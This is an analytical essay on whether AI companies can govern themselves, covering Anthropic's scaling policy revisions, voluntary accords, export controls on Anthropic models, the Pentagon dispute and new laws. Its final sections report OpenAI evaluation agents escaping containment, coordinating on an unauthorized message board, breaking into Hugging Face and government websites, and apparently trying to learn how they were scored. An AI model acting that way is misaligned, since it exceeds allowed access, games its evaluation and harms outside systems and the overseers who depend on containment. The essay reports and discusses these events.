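Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) sorted models into AI safety levels, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. It would then need much stronger protection against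 theft and misuse. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

The promise to pause made safety work urgent for people who might otherwise have ignored it, because an unfinished safeguard could delay a product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That counts as keeping its promise, although eight days before the release Anthropic had amended the policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop some kinds of theft by insiders.

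Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and its replacement as a set of more flexible responses. The Center for AI Safety covered the change in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, under a heading that called the promise Anthropic's "core safety commitment". The policy keeps the safety levels but moves them to an appendix of notes. Anthropic would still delay a model if its leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

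In exchange, Anthropic added more disclosure. The new policy calls for a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists the company's safety goals. It also calls for published risk reports on its models, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. These additions partly answer Wang and colleagues' complaint that nobody outside can check a company's promises. An outside reviewer who finds a safeguard missing can embarrass Anthropic, whereas under version 1 the same finding should have stopped its training run.

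Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because a pause protects the public only if nobody else builds the dangerous model, and a company that falls far behind loses its influence over how others build.

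But Anthropic already had competitors in September 2023, and OpenAI was ahead of it. A promise to pause matters only when a pause is due and would set the company back, which will nearly always be when rivals are close. A company that drops the promise because rivals are close has therefore dropped it in the situation it was meant for. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to be untied once he hears the Sirens.

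The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate, with no exception for what rivals might do. It could answer that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. This is true, but it is a major weakness of the commitments. Anthropic can also revise its own policy whenever it likes, and by 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

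That month the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that is critical of AI companies and funds the Bulletin's *AI Power Trip* project, published its latest AI Safety Index. The index found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, although it had given up the best-known pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

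### Another set of promises

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is less ambitious than its title sounds. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

The accord addresses a gap in the 2023 commitments. Those included a promise to test models for hacking ability and autonomous behavior, but none of the eight covered keeping the tests themselves contained, and in 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other companies' systems from test environments. The signatories now say they will work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,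 back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed. Basu reports that the text sets out four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the company and a board that can supervise independently. That is more checking than the Biden administration obtained, at least on paper, although the document is only one page long.

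Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". If a company breaks its word, the administration would have to decide whether to object, and it has close ties to some of the signatories. OpenAI's Greg Brockman attended the White House meeting, and he and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

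## Do the Bulletin's writers think AI companies can regulate themselves?

The White House accord leaves each company to arrange its own checks and sets no penalty for doing so poorly. Two years earlier, the Bulletin published an argument for making such checks mandatory. Its contributors disagree about how much governments can achieve, but even Ozan Ahmet Cetin, who wants few restrictions on developers, relies on outside experts to find faults in their models.

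### What the atomic bomb can teach

After ChatGPT's release, many people compared AI with nuclear weapons. Altman suggested a regulator like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an outside contribution to the Bulletin, argues that the two technologies are more different than alike.

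The Bulletin's writers accept that nuclear weapons and advanced AI are alike in one way, which is that governments can restrict a physical ingredient of each. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialized chips. But power stations can run without bomb-grade fuel, so inspectors can tell civilian fuel from weapons fuel, whereas the same AI model might help one chemist design a drug and another make a neurotoxin. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move abroad unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it openly. And most AI developers are private companies, which produced 51 notable models in 2023, compared with two from governments.

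Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should focus less on restricting the technology and more on how people use it. They borrow from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous naval maneuvers and gave notice of them. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to report dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty holds countries responsible for their companies' activities in space, which gives governments a reason to control those companies. At home, Klyman and Piliero want governments to require risk assessments in secure facilities before a company releases an advanced system, much like those required for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

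The count of 51 models makes the industry look more scattered than it is, because few firms can afford to train a frontier model. Klyman and Piliero themselves say that chip controls could limit who builds the most advanced models, which is in tension with their advice against a lockdown. Their risk assessments also leave the testing to the company, as the safety frameworks do.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also criticizes the nuclear comparison, arguing that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The commentary begins with an interview in which Hassabis, asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, called for an international institution to govern AI. His proposal can withstand much of the commentary's criticism, because an inspector could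 still examine the few companies that train the largest models even if nobody can contain AI as governments contain uranium.

### Open models and closed companies

In *Memo to Trump*, Cetin (2025) advised the incoming president to stay friendly to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Cetin, an outside contributor, works for the think tank SETA in Washington.

Cetin thinks the usual fears about open models are exaggerated. On safety, Cetin argues in the memo that experts constantly examine these models, find their weaknesses and offer fixes. On China, the argument is that AI changes too quickly for any lead to last, so the United States gains less from secrecy than from getting other countries to build on American systems and standards. Cetin also argues that openness would keep a few owners from taking most of the value, and recommends federal grants, tax credits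 and a consortium with allies to set standards.

Klyman and Piliero had already given a good answer to the safety argument. Little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its guardrails by training it a little further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. A fix to ordinary software protects everyone who installs it, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon won't install the fix, and the old copy will keep working. Short leads don't remove this danger, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

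Cetin is more convincing about corporate power. If universities and small firms can run and study a model themselves, they depend less on one company's decisions about access and price. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted an industry letter that makes a similar case for open-weight models, citing competition and American leadership. Its signatories, including the investment firm 1789 Capital, have an interest in the outcome, but so do the companies with closed models that would gain from restrictions.

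Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model easy to understand. The Bulletin has also run an article on this problem, Abi Olvera's *Why nobody can see inside AI's black box*. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, separates technical complexity, where even the engineers often can't explain a particular output, from secrecy that an institution chooses. A regulator would struggle with the complexity as much as the company does, but a law can end the secrecy. Zico Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever stopped a release for reasons of confidentiality, not technical complexity.

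### Which dangers count as real?

The title of Walter Scheirer's memo to Trump, in the same series as Cetin's, distinguishes real concerns from speculative ones. Goudarzi made the same distinction in 2023. It is appealing because officials have limited time and fraud and biased software are already harming people.

But a danger can go from speculative to real quickly. In early 2025 most officials would have called it speculative that AI agents might break out of a test and attack another company, and in July 2026 it happened. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as overblown and turned away from the subject at the 2025 Paris summit. A government that waits until a danger is plainly real may have to write its rules during the emergency. Until then, only companies would be preparing for it, so a policy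 limited to present harms can leave the largest risks to self-governance by default.

Some of the Bulletin's writers worry more about the people who use AI than about the companies that make it. Slovic and Lin argue that current systems could amplify leaders' psychological blind spots in a nuclear crisis. A company could follow its safety framework perfectly and still have no say in how a president uses its model under pressure. In July 2026, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported from Rome on an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders that urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races and called on the public to mobilize. A Bulletin headline calls for governments to regulate AI social platforms such as Moltbook, where AI agents post to one another, as critical infrastructure.

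### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgment about its own models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described its Mythos models as good at finding security flaws in software and had offered them only to selected organizations that could use them to fix such flaws, according to Techdirt. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails, but kept Mythos 5 limited to vetted companies. The next day Anthropic published an essay arguing that governments should have the power to block dangerous models, according to TechnoLlama's *Fable and the impending AI Cold War*.

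On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A suspected jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. Techdirt reported that the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

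The order was a poor fit for this problem because a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. Its legal basis was also shaky. A Harvard Law Review blog essay pointed out that one rule the Commerce Department cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order applied to all foreigners. The department's letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better.

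Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that cybersecurity experts quickly urged the government to lift the ban. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department eased the block by dropping the license requirement for Mythos 5 for named organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* questioned whether existing law treats access to a model as an export. Nearly three weeks after the original letter, the administration lifted the controls, and Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

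The Bulletin's main contribution was Sherman (2026), *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, published on 28 June in its *AI Power Trip* series. Sherman argued that export controls on digital goods such as software and data "have historically fared far worse" than controls on physical ones. The history of encryption supports him. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but programmers got around the rules by printing the source code in books, which they could legally send abroad.

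The Tech Policy Press article *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that export law has long covered software and source code, so the new element was the legal instrument the White House used against Anthropic. This is compatible with Sherman's claim, because a government can have clear authority over software and still fail to stop people copying it.

Fable is an odd example of Sherman's problem, though, because its users never receive a copy of the model. They send text to computers that Anthropic controls and get text back, so the company could end access for everyone on the day the order arrived. The control was hard to sustain because it also shut out Americans and security workers who had done nothing wrong, and because, as Cody argues, comparable capabilities were still available elsewhere, not because the model leaked. Sherman's history is a much better guide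 to what would happen if someone stole a model's weights or published them.

The episode is only partly encouraging for people who want the state to replace company judgment. The government stopped one of the world's most advanced models in a day, but it had no published standard for how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, who should test it or how a company could appeal. It settled the matter by negotiating safeguards with the company it had overruled. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the order as more evidence that AI needs a more stable regulatory system. Anthropic was not necessarily being hypocritical if it objected, since one can want governments to have the power to block models and also want rules for using it.

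### When the state wants fewer limits

Letting the government, rather than companies, decide how AI is used won't always lead to stricter limits. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that its contract permitted "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March 2026, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

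Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had a serious point, because voters can't remove Dario Amodei the way they can remove a government. But a supplier that won't sell for two purposes hasn't stopped the military from pursuing them. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and the designation went well beyond that. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

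The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

The dispute offers evidence for both sides of the argument about self-governance. Anthropic kept its two limits when doing so was expensive, which it had not done with its promise to pause training. But its rivals were willing to loosen their own safeguards, so one company's limits give the public little protection. Congress could settle the matter for every supplier by legislating on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

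### The companies ask for rules

The heads of the companies say they want binding rules. By mid-2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all backed outside testing. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the week Altman met congressional leaders.

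Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Many people suspect AI companies' motives for proposing regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI supply the solution. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argues that the builders of AI could decide how society governs them, and that this is a more immediate danger than extinction. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*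 (Ahmed, 2026) accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The Bulletin's writers have reason to be suspicious of AI companies. Hsu's (2025) Bulletin article *When It All Comes Crashing Down* described a trillion-dollar bet on generative AI by Silicon Valley and its backers. Executives responsible for such sums have good reason to prefer rules they helped to write. But a proposal is easier to judge by which companies it would burden than by how its author feels. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators would cost a small company a far larger share of its income than they would cost Anthropic. The waiting period would instead fall on whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic or OpenAI.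 A law can protect small firms by exempting them, as California's does.

### The law, and the break-in at Hugging Face

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest requirements fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that ignores its framework now risks a penalty, which it did not under the voluntary commitments. But the company still writes the framework itself, and $1 million is a small penalty for companies that spend billions.

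The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By then OpenAI had failed a severe test of self-governance. In July its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.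 OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Safety frameworks depend on tests like this one to reveal danger before release, but here the test caused the harm. No rival had forced OpenAI to run it with weak containment, although competition may have encouraged the company to hurry. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also reached websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company had not noticed at first.

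After a panel discussion of the containment failures with former OpenAI director Helen Toner, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, backed by investigations. The proposal resembles the incident notices Klyman and Piliero had suggested in the Bulletin, but the investigations matter more here because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

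The new laws are weakest at this stage, before a model reaches customers. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the break-in qualified. In Europe, The Next Web reported in October, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. Governments are still trying to hold the companies responsible. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.
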